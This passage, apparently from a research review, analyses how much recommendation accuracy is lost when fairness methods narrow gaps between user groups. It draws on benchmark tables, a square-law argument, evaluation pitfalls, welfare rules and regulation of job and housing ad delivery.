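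| | Loss penalty, LightGCN | Gender | Last.fm, 539 users | −94% | −5.3% (NDCG@50) |
| | Re-ranking, NGCF | Activity | Epinions, MovieLens, Gowalla | −26% to −56% | −1.1% to +1.2% |
| | In-UCDS, NGCF | Activity | Epinions, MovieLens, Gowalla | −50% to −85% | +3.3% to +11.2% |
| List parity (DP) | Seven methods, LightGCN | Gender | MovieLens-1M | −7% to −52% | −9.7% to −0.8% |
| | The same seven | Gender | Lastfm-360K | −8% to −54% | −14.1% to −4.0% |
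| | FairMI, FairCoRe, FairDDA | Gender | MovieLens-1M | −54% to −59% | +5.5% to +5.9% |
| | The same three | Gender | Lastfm-360K | −54% to −64% | +0.3% to +1.5% |
| Leakage | FairGo, LR-GCCF | Gender | MovieLens-1M | −98% | rating error +5.9% |
| | FairGo, LR-GCCF | Gender | Lastfm-360K | −50% | rating error +0.5% |

When a method narrowed the utility gap on LightGCN or NGCF, the change in overall NDCG was usually between a 1 per cent loss and a 4 per cent gain. That range excludes failures such as SVD-GCN, which lost more than half its accuracy after graph augmentation. It also makes the methods look better than a fair comparison would, because several had validation data or extra training terms that the base model lacked.

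For list parity, halving DP typically lowers NDCG by 1 to 5 per cent. FairMI and FairDDA are more accurate than plain LightGCN, but they are 0.5 to 3.5 per cent less accurate than versions of themselves trained with only the accuracy-related loss terms. FairGo and FDA are outliers.

Removing nearly all the gender information from film embeddings raised rating error by 5 to 6 per cent, which cannot be converted into a change in NDCG.

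### Why the last part of a gap costs the most

Training a recommender only for accuracy ideally brings it to a maximum, where no small change to its embeddings would make it more accurate. Near this maximum, a small change that improves accuracy for the disadvantaged group reduces accuracy for the advantaged group, and the two effects almost cancel when weighted by group size. The remaining loss comes from the curvature of the accuracy function around the maximum, and it grows faster than the change itself.

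Write $\delta$ for a small change in the model's parameters, $H$ for the curvature of accuracy at the peak, and $a$ for the rate at which the utility gap shrinks as each parameter moves. Then

$$\text{accuracy loss}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,\qquad\text{reduction in gap}\approx a^\top\delta$$

Suppose the initial gap is $g_0$ and an operator wants to close a share $s$ of it. The change that does so with the least loss of accuracy has a cost of

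$$\text{cost}(s)\approx\frac{g_0^2}{2\,a^\top H^{-1}a}\;s^2$$

So the accuracy loss rises with the square of the share of the gap closed. If closing a fifth of the gap loses 0.2 per cent, closing half loses 1.25 per cent and closing all of it loses 5 per cent. The first tenth loses 0.05 per cent and the last tenth 0.95 per cent, nineteen times as much. The formula also implies that, other things equal, closing a gap twice as wide loses four times as much accuracy. The denominator is large when the model can shift accuracy from one group to the other with little other effect, which is easier if the groups choose different items.

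The argument can fail in at least three ways. One is that recommendation lists are discrete, so NDCG doesn't change until two items swap places. Averaging over thousands of users smooths out most of these jumps, but they remain visible on a small dataset. A re-ranker that first makes the swaps that lose the least predicted score can even restore quadratic growth in the total loss of predicted score, if the score differences between neighbouring candidates are spread evenly from zero upwards.

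A poorly tuned base model starts below its peak accuracy, so the cost of closing the gap has a linear term and can be negative. For example, if the cost is $5s^2-2s$ per cent, where $s$ is the share of the gap closed, accuracy rises until a fifth of the gap is closed, returns to its starting level at two fifths, and is 3 per cent lower when the gap is fully closed.

The same thing can happen to a well-tuned model, because the parameters that minimize the training loss differ from those that work best on the test items. A fairness term may move the model towards the best test parameters or away from them, so even a mild constraint can noticeably raise or lower accuracy.

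### Weight sweeps

*Aligning Performance with Contribution* (Zhang, Fang and Sun, 2027) reports the largest published sweep, which covers 100 combinations of two fairness weights, each ranging from 0 to 5. The model was DeepFM, a neural network that does not use the interaction graph, trained on MovieLens-100K. NDCG@10 peaked at 0.3444 with weights of 0.01 and 0, and fell by roughly 5 to 10 per cent at high weights.

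This matches the general shape of the argument, with little loss near the optimum and more further away, but it is a weak test of whether loss grows with the square of the distance. The first weight evens out accuracy among users who contribute similar amounts to training. The second rewards the model for serving heavy contributors at least as well as light ones, which can widen the gap between active and inactive users. Their measure of this ordering is a rank correlation, although it shares the abbreviation UGF with the utility gap.

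The weights are also a poor measure of how strict the constraint is. For small weights, the parameters should shift in proportion to the weight, and the accuracy loss should grow with the square of that shift. This scaling clearly does not hold across the full range, since a weight of 5 does not reduce accuracy 250,000 times as much as a weight of 0.01. The ordering penalty drops to zero once the groups are in the desired order, and the algorithm rebalances the competing objectives during training. A proper test would plot accuracy against the share of the gap closed.

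Chen and colleagues report such figures for the five fairness levels of their method, Cofair, with and without its per-user penalty on gender leakage.

| Fairness level | DP@10, full method | NDCG@10 | DP@10, without per-user penalty | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2707 | 0.2015 | 0.2727 | 0.2080 |
| 2 | 0.2508 | 0.1996 | 0.2691 | 0.2067 |
| 3 | 0.2329 | 0.1980 | 0.2652 | 0.2064 |
| 4 | 0.2017 | 0.1987 | 0.2601 | 0.2033 |
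| 5 | 0.1891 | 0.1913 | 0.2068 | 0.2028 |

With the full method, going from level 1 to level 4 cuts DP by 25 per cent and NDCG by 1.4 per cent. The last step, to level 5, cuts DP by a further 0.0126 but brings the total NDCG loss to 5.1 per cent. Under the square law, starting from level 1, the total loss would have been about 1.9 per cent. Without the per-user penalty, by contrast, nearly all the loss comes in the first three steps, and the last step brings most of the fairness gain with almost no further loss. The per-user guarantee appears to lower NDCG by about 2 per cent, judging by the two versions where their DP is nearly equal (0.1987 with the penalty at level 4, against 0.2028 without it at level 5).

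Chen and colleagues do not name the base model behind these figures. They plot separate curves for LightGCN, which they describe as covering a narrower range of fairness levels on Lastfm-360K, with minimal loss of accuracy.

Evidence from other kinds of recommender also suggests that accuracy falls steeply when the fairness penalty is high. One experiment with *FACTER* (2025), a method for recommenders built on large language models, varied the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.9. On MovieLens-1M, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the number of fairness violations from 18 to 5 and lowered NDCG by 0.2 per cent. At 0.7 there were 2 violations and NDCG was down 6.1 per cent. At 0.9 there were still 2 violations, and NDCG was down 11.4 per cent. On Amazon data, NDCG first rose by 2.4 per cent and then fell to 6.3 per cent below its starting point, as would be expected if the model did not start at its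 highest accuracy.

Putting too much weight on the fairness term can reduce fairness as well as accuracy. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) trains against discriminators for both users and items. An adversarial weight of 0.001 doubled the paper's parity score and reduced utility by 2.1 per cent. At 0.1, training became unstable, and both parity and accuracy were worse than at 0.001. FairIB showed the same pattern on LightGCN.

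Two more weight sweeps are relevant to graph data, though neither concerns accuracy gaps between men and women. *Disentangling Popularity and Quality* (2025) uses edge classification to give less popular items more exposure. Moderate weights of about 0.3 to 0.6 achieved most of the benefit with a minor loss of NDCG, and accuracy began to fall earlier on denser datasets. *Leveraging Opposite Gender Interaction Ratio as a Path towards Fairness* (2024) proposes a re-ranker for online dating and tests it on matrix factorisation and graph models including NGCF. With matrix factorisation, accuracy and fairness generally rose together as the weight increased, which suggests that the base model had room for improvement.

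The square law is therefore more useful as a warning than as a formula for predicting accuracy loss. A method that closes a fifth of a gap with almost no loss of accuracy has not been shown to close the rest with little loss. In several sweeps, accuracy also falls faster than the law predicts when the fairness constraint is strict.

### Tuning of the base model

The percentage loss in accuracy depends on the starting score. Four studies report NDCG@10 for untreated LightGCN on MovieLens-1M: 0.079 (Kang), 0.125 (Boratto and colleagues), 0.132 (Baidya and colleagues) and 0.202 (Xu and colleagues). A drop of 0.004 would be a 5 per cent loss in the first study and a 2 per cent loss in the last.

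Some of that spread comes from different test procedures, but tuning and implementation can matter just as much. The 2022 comparison by Boratto and colleagues includes two versions of ALS, a form of matrix factorisation, taken from the code of two different fairness papers. On the same Last.fm sample, one had a rating error of 1.490 and the other 1.145. A fairness method that adds ratings by fake users cut the first error to 1.189. Reported alone, that is a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy, but the other version was already more accurate without the method.

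Poor tuning can also exaggerate the accuracy loss. If researchers carefully tune the base model and then add a fairness term without retuning, some of the measured loss comes from outdated settings. They should tune both models with the same effort.

### Data preparation and negative samples

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 517 papers and found that studies often describe their data splits inconsistently, so the same label can refer to different experiments. It also found that the most common data preparation is filtering out users and items with few interactions. In fairness research, this filter can remove many of the users whom the system serves worst.

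Datasets with the same name can differ between studies. Chen and colleagues use a version of Lastfm-360K with 48,386 users, as do Xu and colleagues, but one version has 36,775 artists and the other has 21,711. On MovieLens, Chen and colleagues count every rating as a positive choice, while Zhang and colleagues count only ratings of 4 or more.

Training on rankings also requires negative examples, which are items the user has not chosen. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of negatives per positive from one to three in their own method, DeepFM's NDCG on MovieLens-100K rose 15 per cent, from 0.3303 to 0.3787. On Amazon office products, going from one to seven halved the NDCG of NCF, another neural recommender, from 0.2131 to 0.1040. These changes are larger than almost any fairness cost in the table above. A competing method, FairNS, draws between one and eight negatives per positive,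 depending on the user's group. Its NDCG on MovieLens-100K with DeepFM is 16 per cent above that of the untreated model, which uses one, but much of this gain is probably unrelated to fairness.

Ranking against sampled negatives also distorts the measured cost. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, rank each hidden item against 99 randomly chosen ones instead of the full catalogue. Suppose a fairness method pushes a relevant film from rank 5 to rank 15 among MovieLens-100K's 1,682 films. In a full ranking, its contribution to NDCG@10 drops from 0.39 to zero. Among 99 random films, an average of 0.2 would rank above it before the change and 0.8 after, so its expected score falls only from about 0.92 to 0.76. The sampled test shows a 17 per cent loss even though the film is no longer in the user's top 10.

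The sampled test can also overstate the accuracy cost. A film's fall from rank 100 to rank 300 makes no difference to a user who sees ten films, but in the sampled test it typically moves the film from about seventh place to outside the top ten.

### Variation between runs and small datasets

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same model give different scores. Zhang and colleagues report an average NDCG of 0.3355 over five runs of untreated DeepFM on MovieLens-100K, with a spread of 0.0233, or 7 per cent of the average. The best point in their sweep of 100 settings is 2.7 per cent above that average. The highest of 100 noisy results is usually high partly by luck, so measuring accuracy losses from it makes them look larger.

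Their method lowered DeepFM's NDCG by 1.5 per cent at its final settings. If the published spreads are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the margin of error on that drop is about 6 percentage points either way. Measuring a drop to within 1 point when both models vary by 7 per cent would take nearly 400 runs of each.

An easier solution is to give both models the same split, test negatives and random seed, and compare them run by run. On Amazon office products, most methods in the study have a spread of around 20 per cent of their NDCG, probably because some runs had harder data than others. Paired comparisons would remove most of that spread.

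The number of users sets a second limit, which retraining cannot remove. The Last.fm sample in the 2022 comparison has 268 users. If individual NDCG scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap between two equal halves of that sample has a standard error of 0.024. One model, STAMP, had a gender gap of the same size. With so few users, a method can appear to close a gap that never existed, or open one by chance, as probably happened with some of the augmented graphs on the smaller Foursquare data.

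### What gets published

*Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* counted 27 studies that used MovieLens with users' sensitive attributes, 22 of which intervened during training. When so many teams develop methods on one dataset, the published methods are likely to be those that happened to work there, since a method that lost 15 per cent in accuracy on MovieLens would have been hard to publish.

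The reported loss of accuracy also depends on how a study chooses each method's settings. Zhang and colleagues chose them by a combined score, $Q$, which multiplies NDCG by their own measure of alignment between contribution and performance. They compared their method with AFRL, an adversarial method that hides sensitive attributes, but $Q$ does not measure how well a method hides them. AFRL's loss of NDCG relative to the untreated model ranged from 4 to 69 per cent over nine combinations of model and dataset. Because the settings were chosen for another purpose, these figures do not measure how much accuracy is lost by hiding gender.

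Some published results are also hard to check. For their 2022 comparison, Boratto and colleagues collected fifteen fairness methods from leading conferences and journals and asked the researchers for any missing code. They could get only eight to work with reasonable effort. They also note that most of the original evaluations compared a method only with a recommender that had no fairness method applied.

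### Comparisons under one protocol

Those eight methods were tested with the same splits, tuning and metrics on MovieLens-1M and the small Last.fm sample. The table shows some of the results for ranked lists on MovieLens-1M, with gender as the attribute. None of these base models uses a graph.

| Method | Base model | NDCG | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | BiasedMF | 0.112 → 0.112 | 0.016 → 0.013 |
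| Re-ranking | NCF | 0.120 → 0.120 | 0.018 → 0.015 |
| Re-ranking | PMF | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.020 → 0.015 |
| Resampling the training data | ItemKNN | 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 |
| Resampling the training data | UserKNN | 0.137 → 0.131 | 0.031 → 0.024 |
| Neighbourhoods balanced by gender | SLIM-U | 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 |
| Co-clustering | LBM | 0.044 → 0.021 | 0.006 → 0.004 |

Boratto and colleagues concluded that the methods generally had little effect on accuracy, and that only a few of them reduced unfairness substantially. Re-ranking did not reduce accuracy, but it closed only a fifth or a quarter of the gap. Resampling, which gives men and women equal weight in the training data, closed about the same share and lowered accuracy by over 4 per cent. By the square law, we would expect small losses when a method closes so little of the gap, so these results don't show how much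 accuracy would be lost by closing all of it.

The re-ranker comes from Li and colleagues. It raised overall accuracy in their Amazon experiments, but that gain did not reappear. Group size may be part of the reason, since women are a minority on MovieLens.

The results varied with the dataset and the user attribute. On the Last.fm sample, re-ranking by age widened the gap between groups for all four base models. Balancing neighbourhoods by age instead of gender lowered SLIM-U's NDCG on MovieLens by 43 per cent. Often, either parity in predicted scores or equality in accuracy improved while the other worsened.

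The only graph model in the comparison was FairGo's, and the test measured its rating error, not the quality of its recommendation lists. Newer work has not filled this gap. The *Reproducibility Companion Paper* for In-UCDS includes NGCF, but it comes from the team that developed the method. *A Reproducibility Study on Recommender Systems and Fairness Aware Models* (Nehzati, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, runs five fairness methods through one pipeline on MovieLens-100K and Steam, but it studies popular and unpopular items and uses matrix factorisation and the sequence model SASRec as base models. An independent test of user-fairness methods on LightGCN, with equal tuning and results for each group, would do more to establish how much accuracy is lost than another new method would.

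### Pareto frontiers

A Pareto frontier shows the available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, while a single percentage describes only one setting of one method. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and better on one. The frontier consists of all the systems that no other system dominates. Moving along it toward more fairness always reduces accuracy, but an operator whose system is off the frontier could improve one without giving up the other.

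Among Xu and colleagues' ten methods and plain LightGCN, FairDDA has the best NDCG@10 and the best DP@10 on both datasets, so it is the only point on the frontier. If recall replaces NDCG, the frontier on LastFM has three points, FairMI, FairCoRe and FairDDA. FairDDA's DP is 22 per cent lower than FairMI's, and its recall is 0.4 per cent lower, a difference that is not statistically significant. Including FairDDA without its fairness term would add another point to the frontier, with higher accuracy and much worse parity. An empirical frontier therefore depends on which systems researchers have tested, and a better method can move all of it.

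*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyzes the tradeoff theoretically, with two groups and a weight on each group's errors. The frontier's shape depends on three models: the best one for each group and the one with the smallest gap. In a balanced problem, each group has the lower error under the model that is best for it. Shifting the weight from one group to the other then traces the whole frontier, and the two errors are equal somewhere along it. In a skewed problem, one group has the lower error even under the model that is best for the other. Equalizing the errors then requires a model that is worse for both groups than that model. Film recommendation might be skewed, since men get higher NDCG under most models. Training LightGCN on MovieLens for women's accuracy alone would help test this.

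A simple formula that combines accuracy and fairness into one score can mislead researchers when they rank systems. With NCF on Amazon office products, Zhang and colleagues' $Q$ is higher for their own method (0.078) than for FairNS (0.073), although their method's NDCG is 55 per cent lower.

Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, propose to measure how far a system is from the best achievable compromise. They built the score for fairness to individual items, meaning that every item should get equal exposure. Their algorithm constructs the frontier from the test data:

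1. It gives every user the most accurate list possible, using the hidden test items, and fills any spare places with the least exposed items.
2. It replaces the most frequently recommended item in one user's list with an item that has had little or no exposure, choosing the replacement that hurts accuracy least.
3. It records accuracy and fairness after each replacement and stops when exposure is as even as possible. With 1,000 users, ten places each and 2,000 items, no item would then appear more than five times.

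The evaluator then chooses a point on this frontier, such as the midpoint if accuracy and fairness matter equally, and calculates each system's straight-line distance from it. In the paper's illustration, one system has the best average of the two scores, 0.55, but lies 0.582 from the midpoint. Another averages 0.50 but is closer to the chosen balance, at a distance of 0.376. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested other distance measures and other points on the frontier, and found the score more robust than existing joint measures.

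The method does not carry over directly to utility gaps between users. An algorithm with access to the hidden items can give everyone a perfect list, so NDCG is 1 for both groups and the gap is zero. The frontier is then a single point, and the distance to it does not measure the trade-offs available to a real recommender. List parity is a better candidate because men's and women's hidden items differ, so even an algorithm with access to them has to trade accuracy against similarity between the two groups' lists.

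## When a fairness gain is worth the accuracy loss

Choosing among fairness methods requires judging whose accuracy matters and how much, though some choices need little such judgement. An operator can switch to a method that gives the same fairness with higher accuracy without settling any ethical question. Rejecting a method that leaves both groups worse off takes more argument, and the choice is hardest when one group gains and the other loses.

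### Looking for a better method first

Methods with the same utility gap are easy to compare, because each group's score follows from the overall score and the gap. If $p_A$ and $p_D$ are the two groups' shares of users and $g$ is the gap, then

$$\text{NDCG}(G_D)=\text{NDCG}-p_A\,g,\qquad \text{NDCG}(G_A)=\text{NDCG}+p_D\,g$$

When two methods leave the same accuracy gap between the two user groups, the one with the higher overall NDCG is more accurate for both, so neither group has a reason to prefer the other method.

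Better list parity does not guarantee better recommendations for a particular group. FairGNN beats FairGo on both parity and overall accuracy on MovieLens, but without separate accuracy scores for women and men, an operator cannot tell whether women would be better off with FairGNN.

The main objection to this test is that nobody can try every method. Each trial takes engineering time and computation, and the best method on MovieLens may not be the best on the operator's own data. While the operator runs these trials, the disadvantaged group keeps getting worse recommendations. A sensible minimum is to try the options that take little time and computation: a different base model, a re-ranker, and the accuracy-related loss terms without the fairness term.

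### Whether the disadvantaged group gains

The formula above also gives a check for levelling down. If a method narrows the gap by $\Delta g$ and lowers overall NDCG by $c$, the disadvantaged group's score changes by $p_A\,\Delta g-c$, so the group gains only if $p_A\,\Delta g>c$.

*Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* reports a case in which re-ranking narrowed the gap between two user groups but lowered accuracy for both. With matrix factorisation using the BPR loss on Last.fm, the NDCG gap between the 20 per cent of users with the most popular items and everyone else fell from 0.0206 to 0.0187, a 9 per cent improvement in fairness by that measure alone. Overall NDCG fell from 0.0290 to 0.0284. Because the advantaged users are 20 per cent of the total, the narrower gap alone would have raised the disadvantaged group's NDCG by 0.2 × 0.0019 = 0.0004.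 This was less than the overall loss of 0.0006, so the group's NDCG fell from 0.0249 to 0.0246. The advantaged users' NDCG fell from 0.0455 to 0.0433.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why such results are common. A parity measure requires two numbers to be equal but does not fix their level. Developers then pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement, which usually means raising one group's number a little and lowering the other's. Their example is a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Developers can flag more uncertain cases among Black patients until false alarms become too frequent. If a gap remains, they can close it only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps neither group.

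The levelling-down objection in moral philosophy rests on the premise that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for no one. Strict egalitarians reject that premise because they believe inequality is bad in itself. Most egalitarians are pluralists who value both equality and welfare, so they can accept that levelling down makes a situation better in one respect but worse overall.

A more practical reply is that levelling down can have indirect benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. The measure was temporary and meant to extend the right. They contrast it with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. Both policies treated everyone equally, but closing the pools expressed contempt for the people who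 had asked for access.

They also think that removing an entrenched advantage can be justified when people compete for something scarce. Giving men worse film recommendations frees up nothing for women, because any number of people can watch the same film. But a job vacancy usually goes to one person. If a job platform stops recommending a vacancy mainly to men, women who already saw it face fewer competitors, so they can benefit even if their own NDCG stays the same.

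Instead of parity, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, which set a floor for every group. In a recommender, the operator might require an NDCG of at least 0.22 for women and leave men's at 0.25. Lowering men's score would not help meet that requirement. Choosing a floor is difficult because a model may be unable to reach it for people whose tastes are hard to predict.

### How much a gain to the worse-off has to count

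Re-ranking VAECF's recommendations on Epinions helped one group and hurt the other. The advantaged users were again the 20 per cent with the most popular items in their histories. Their NDCG fell from 0.0601 to 0.0500, while that of the other 80 per cent rose from 0.0405 to 0.0420. Overall NDCG fell by 1.8 per cent. The change is worth making only if each point gained by the disadvantaged group counts for at least

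$$w^*=\frac{p_A\times\text{loss}}{p_D\times\text{gain}}=\frac{0.2\times0.0101}{0.8\times0.0015}\approx1.7$$

points lost by the advantaged group. Because the published scores are rounded to four decimals, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 1.8.

The same calculation works wherever a study reports results by group. When Boratto and colleagues added edges to LightGCN on Last.FM-1M, women gained about 1.10 points and men lost 0.46, assuming that men were the better-served group. Women are 21.5 per cent of the users, so the break-even weight is about 1.5. On MovieLens the break-even weight was zero because men lost nothing. No weight is high enough to justify levelling down, since the worse-served group gains nothing.

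Whether 1.7 is too much to ask depends on the welfare rule. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, choose rankings by maximising a sum of concave functions of users' utilities (and, in their full version, of items' exposure). For users alone, the sum is

$$W=\sum_i\psi(u_i),\qquad \psi(u)=\begin{cases}u^{\alpha}&\alpha>0\\ \log u&\alpha=0\\ -u^{\alpha}&\alpha<0\end{cases}$$

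With $\alpha=1$, the rule ranks outcomes by total utility. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more priority to people who have little, and as $\alpha$ falls without limit, the rule approaches leximin, which puts the worst-off person first, then the next worst-off, and so on. Maximin is simpler and depends only on how the worst-off person fares.

Treating everyone in a group as having the group's average NDCG, one can work out how much each rule weights the disadvantaged group's gain relative to the other group's loss:

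| Rule | Relative weight of the gain | Is the VAECF change an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy (α = 1) | 1 | No |
| Logarithm (α = 0) | 1.33 | No |
| α = −1 | 1.77 | Yes, narrowly |
| Maximin | unlimited | Yes |

Each rule has a well-known weakness. Adding up accuracy ignores how it is distributed, so a small gain for a well-served majority can outweigh a serious loss for a minority. Under maximin, the VAECF change would still be an improvement if the advantaged group's NDCG had dropped to 0.0420, which would have cut overall accuracy by 5 per cent. A priority rule avoids both extremes, but Do and colleagues leave the choice of $\alpha$ to the practitioner, who can justify almost any trade-off by choosing it after seeing the results.

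Generalised Lorenz curves sometimes show which of two outcomes is better without a choice of $\alpha$. Each curve plots the running total of users' utility, starting with the worst-off user and ending with the best-off. If one curve is never below another and is above it somewhere, its outcome is better under every rule that values higher utility and gives priority to the worse-off. The next table gives two points on each curve for 100 typical VAECF users on Epinions.

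| Lists | NDCG, 80% | NDCG, 20% | Total for worst-off 80 | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0405 | 0.0601 | 3.24 | 4.44 |
| Re-ranked | 0.0420 | 0.0500 | 3.36 | 4.36 |
| Re-ranked for the 80% only | 0.0420 | 0.0601 | 3.36 | 4.56 |

The choice between the first two curves depends on the weight because they cross. The third row, in which the advantaged users keep their original lists, is better than either, so the loss to those users was avoidable. The break-even weight matters more for methods that act during training, where both groups share one set of item embeddings and a gain for one group may require a loss for the other.

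The verdict also depends on how the groups are defined. When the advantaged group was the most active 5 per cent of users, re-ranking VAECF on Epinions cut that group's NDCG from 0.0801 to 0.0488 and raised everyone else's from 0.0425 to 0.0459. The re-ranked curve is then higher throughout, so the change is an improvement by every rule in the table, even though the most active users lost 39 per cent of their accuracy.

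Do and colleagues designed their method as an alternative to subtracting a penalty for inequality from total utility. Such a penalty can favour results that leave everyone worse off. In the Last.fm example, re-ranking lowered both groups' scores, reducing overall NDCG by 0.0006 and the gap between the groups by 0.0019. An objective that subtracts more than about a third of the gap from overall NDCG would still favour the re-ranked lists. A sum of increasing functions of the two groups' scores cannot favour them, because it falls when both scores fall.

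All of these rules assume that NDCG is comparable between people and measures something they care about. They are also harder to apply to individuals, because with average NDCG around 0.04, many users have no hits in a test, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Do and colleagues add a small constant to avoid this, and they use estimated preferences rather than test hits. An operator who used test hits would give priority to people who were merely unlucky in one test.

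### What a 3 per cent loss means to one user

A 3 per cent loss from LightGCN's NDCG@10 of 0.2018 on MovieLens is 0.006. For a user with at least ten relevant hidden films, a perfect list scores 4.54 points before normalisation, so the loss is 0.0275 points. A hit in tenth place adds 0.29 points. The user would therefore lose a tenth-place hit in about one list out of ten, or a first-place hit in about one list out of 36. On sparse data, where each user has one hidden item and the average NDCG@10 is 0.04, the same percentage loss would mean losing a tenth-place hit in about one list out of 240.

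Few people would notice a 3 per cent fall in average accuracy if everyone shared it equally. But the average can also fall by 3 per cent because 3 per cent of typical users lose every good recommendation they had, and those users probably would notice. An operator should therefore check how losses are distributed, especially how much the worst-affected users lose, before deciding that the average loss is small enough to ignore.

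A change in NDCG also doesn't translate directly into satisfaction or sales. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional view that relevant recommendations create value for consumers, which becomes value for the business through higher sales or retention. The offline fairness experiments don't measure whether users notice the new lists, enjoy the service less or leave, so they can't be used to estimate how much a given change in NDCG affects any of these outcomes.

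An operator can measure how the new recommendation lists affect retention by giving them to a random half of users. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in monthly retention from 50 to 49.5 per cent, the experiment would need roughly 160,000 users in each half. Detecting the same change among women alone, on a service where they are 28 per cent of users, would take about 570,000 users in each half. A smaller platform cannot use this method to rule out a commercially important loss or to show that women benefit.

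Offline results also leave out what happens over time. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a feedback loop in speech recognition in which people with non-native accents get worse service and stop using the product, so the model receives less data from them and gets even worse. The same could happen to women on a film site. A method that keeps them using the site might make up for its initial accuracy loss, but only an experiment that runs for months would show this.

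### Films, jobs and the law

The history of exclusion, the law, and the way one missed opportunity can lead to more all strengthen the case for fairness in jobs, housing and credit. High stakes alone don't make a fairness gain worth more than an accuracy loss, because they make both more important. For example, a man who misses a suitable vacancy is harmed just as a woman is.

Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not state which normative claim they were addressing. Many dealt with questions that showed no sign of public debate outside computer science, such as whether it is fair to recommend niche films, though there is such a debate about job recommendations. In the VAECF example, the people who lost accuracy were those whose histories held the most popular items. It is hard to see why liking popular products should count as an unjust advantage,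 and without an argument that it does, there is little basis for weighting anyone's gain at 1.7. A gender gap in job recommendations could justify a higher weight.

In the European Union, the AI Act classifies systems that place targeted job adverts as high-risk, as Baumann notes. Annex III of the Act also lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not film and music recommenders. The duties for listed systems do not apply yet. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not change the requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight. Duties to disclose AI interactions took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

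The delay came with a package that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The delay does not suspend the EU's older non-discrimination law.

In the United States, the most specific rules for a system of this kind came from a 2022 settlement between Meta and the Department of Justice over housing adverts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the terms as of June 2025. Meta had to compare each group's share of an advert's impressions with that group's share of impressions in the eligible audience. Among adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the difference had to stay within 10 percentage points for 91.7 per cent of adverts by gender and 81 per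 cent by estimated race. Meta voluntarily extended its system for reducing these differences to job and credit adverts, but in a small test it had much less effect on them than on housing adverts.

This is a form of list parity, applied to each advert separately. A method that equalises NDCG between men and women might not meet it. Where a legal standard applies, the operator has to start from its definition of fairness and can then use accuracy to choose among the methods that comply.

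Mittelstadt and colleagues report that American courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy, including in the case of the Jackson swimming pools, because those courts focus on equal treatment. Its status is more complicated in EU law, because that law is also meant to improve the position of disadvantaged groups.

### When a parity rule means fewer adverts for everyone

Unlike film recommendations, adverts have limited budgets and compete for space, so a parity rule can reduce the total number of people who see something valuable.

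Suppose a platform shows a job advert to 100 men and 10 women. Showing this advert instead of the next-best one earns the platform one cent more for each of those men, but would lose it two cents for each additional woman. A new rule requires the platform to show the advert to equal numbers of men and women. Adding 90 women would cost 180 cents and dropping 90 men would cost 90, so the platform drops the men. Women gain nothing, and 90 fewer people see the job. If the rule also kept the total at 110, the platform would have to show the advert to 55 men and 55 women, at a cost of 135 cents.

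Baumann et al. found the same pattern in simulations of advert delivery. When one group was more expensive to reach, fairness rules were likely to benefit no group. The rules could prevent this by making the platform bear the cost instead of passing it on to users or advertisers.

Imana and colleagues tested the effect on real users. Meta's system raises or lowers an advertiser's bids to bring the audience closer to the required mix. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, each for a day on a budget of 20 dollars, and switched the system on for one advert in each pair by declaring it a housing advert. By the system's own measure, the racial mix differed from the required mix by more than 10 percentage points in all 18 tests of race when the system was off, and by less than 10 points in all 18 when it was on.

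Adverts under the system reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six tests of a hair-product advert, both groups compared saw it less. The two adverts in each pair ran on separate audiences, so competing advertisers could account for some of the difference between them, though the researchers repeated each test on three audiences.

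They then tried a simpler method, which split the 20 dollars equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Meta's system therefore fails the first test, because a better method was available. The researchers do not present budget-splitting as a complete solution, because it does not guarantee equal impressions and advertisers may not know the demographics of their audience.

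The settlement's measure made matters worse. It counted impressions, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have counted as perfectly equal. It also counted adverts rather than people. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues estimate that a platform could exclude 79 per cent of all impressions by exempting the largest 19 per cent of adverts, as the race target allowed.

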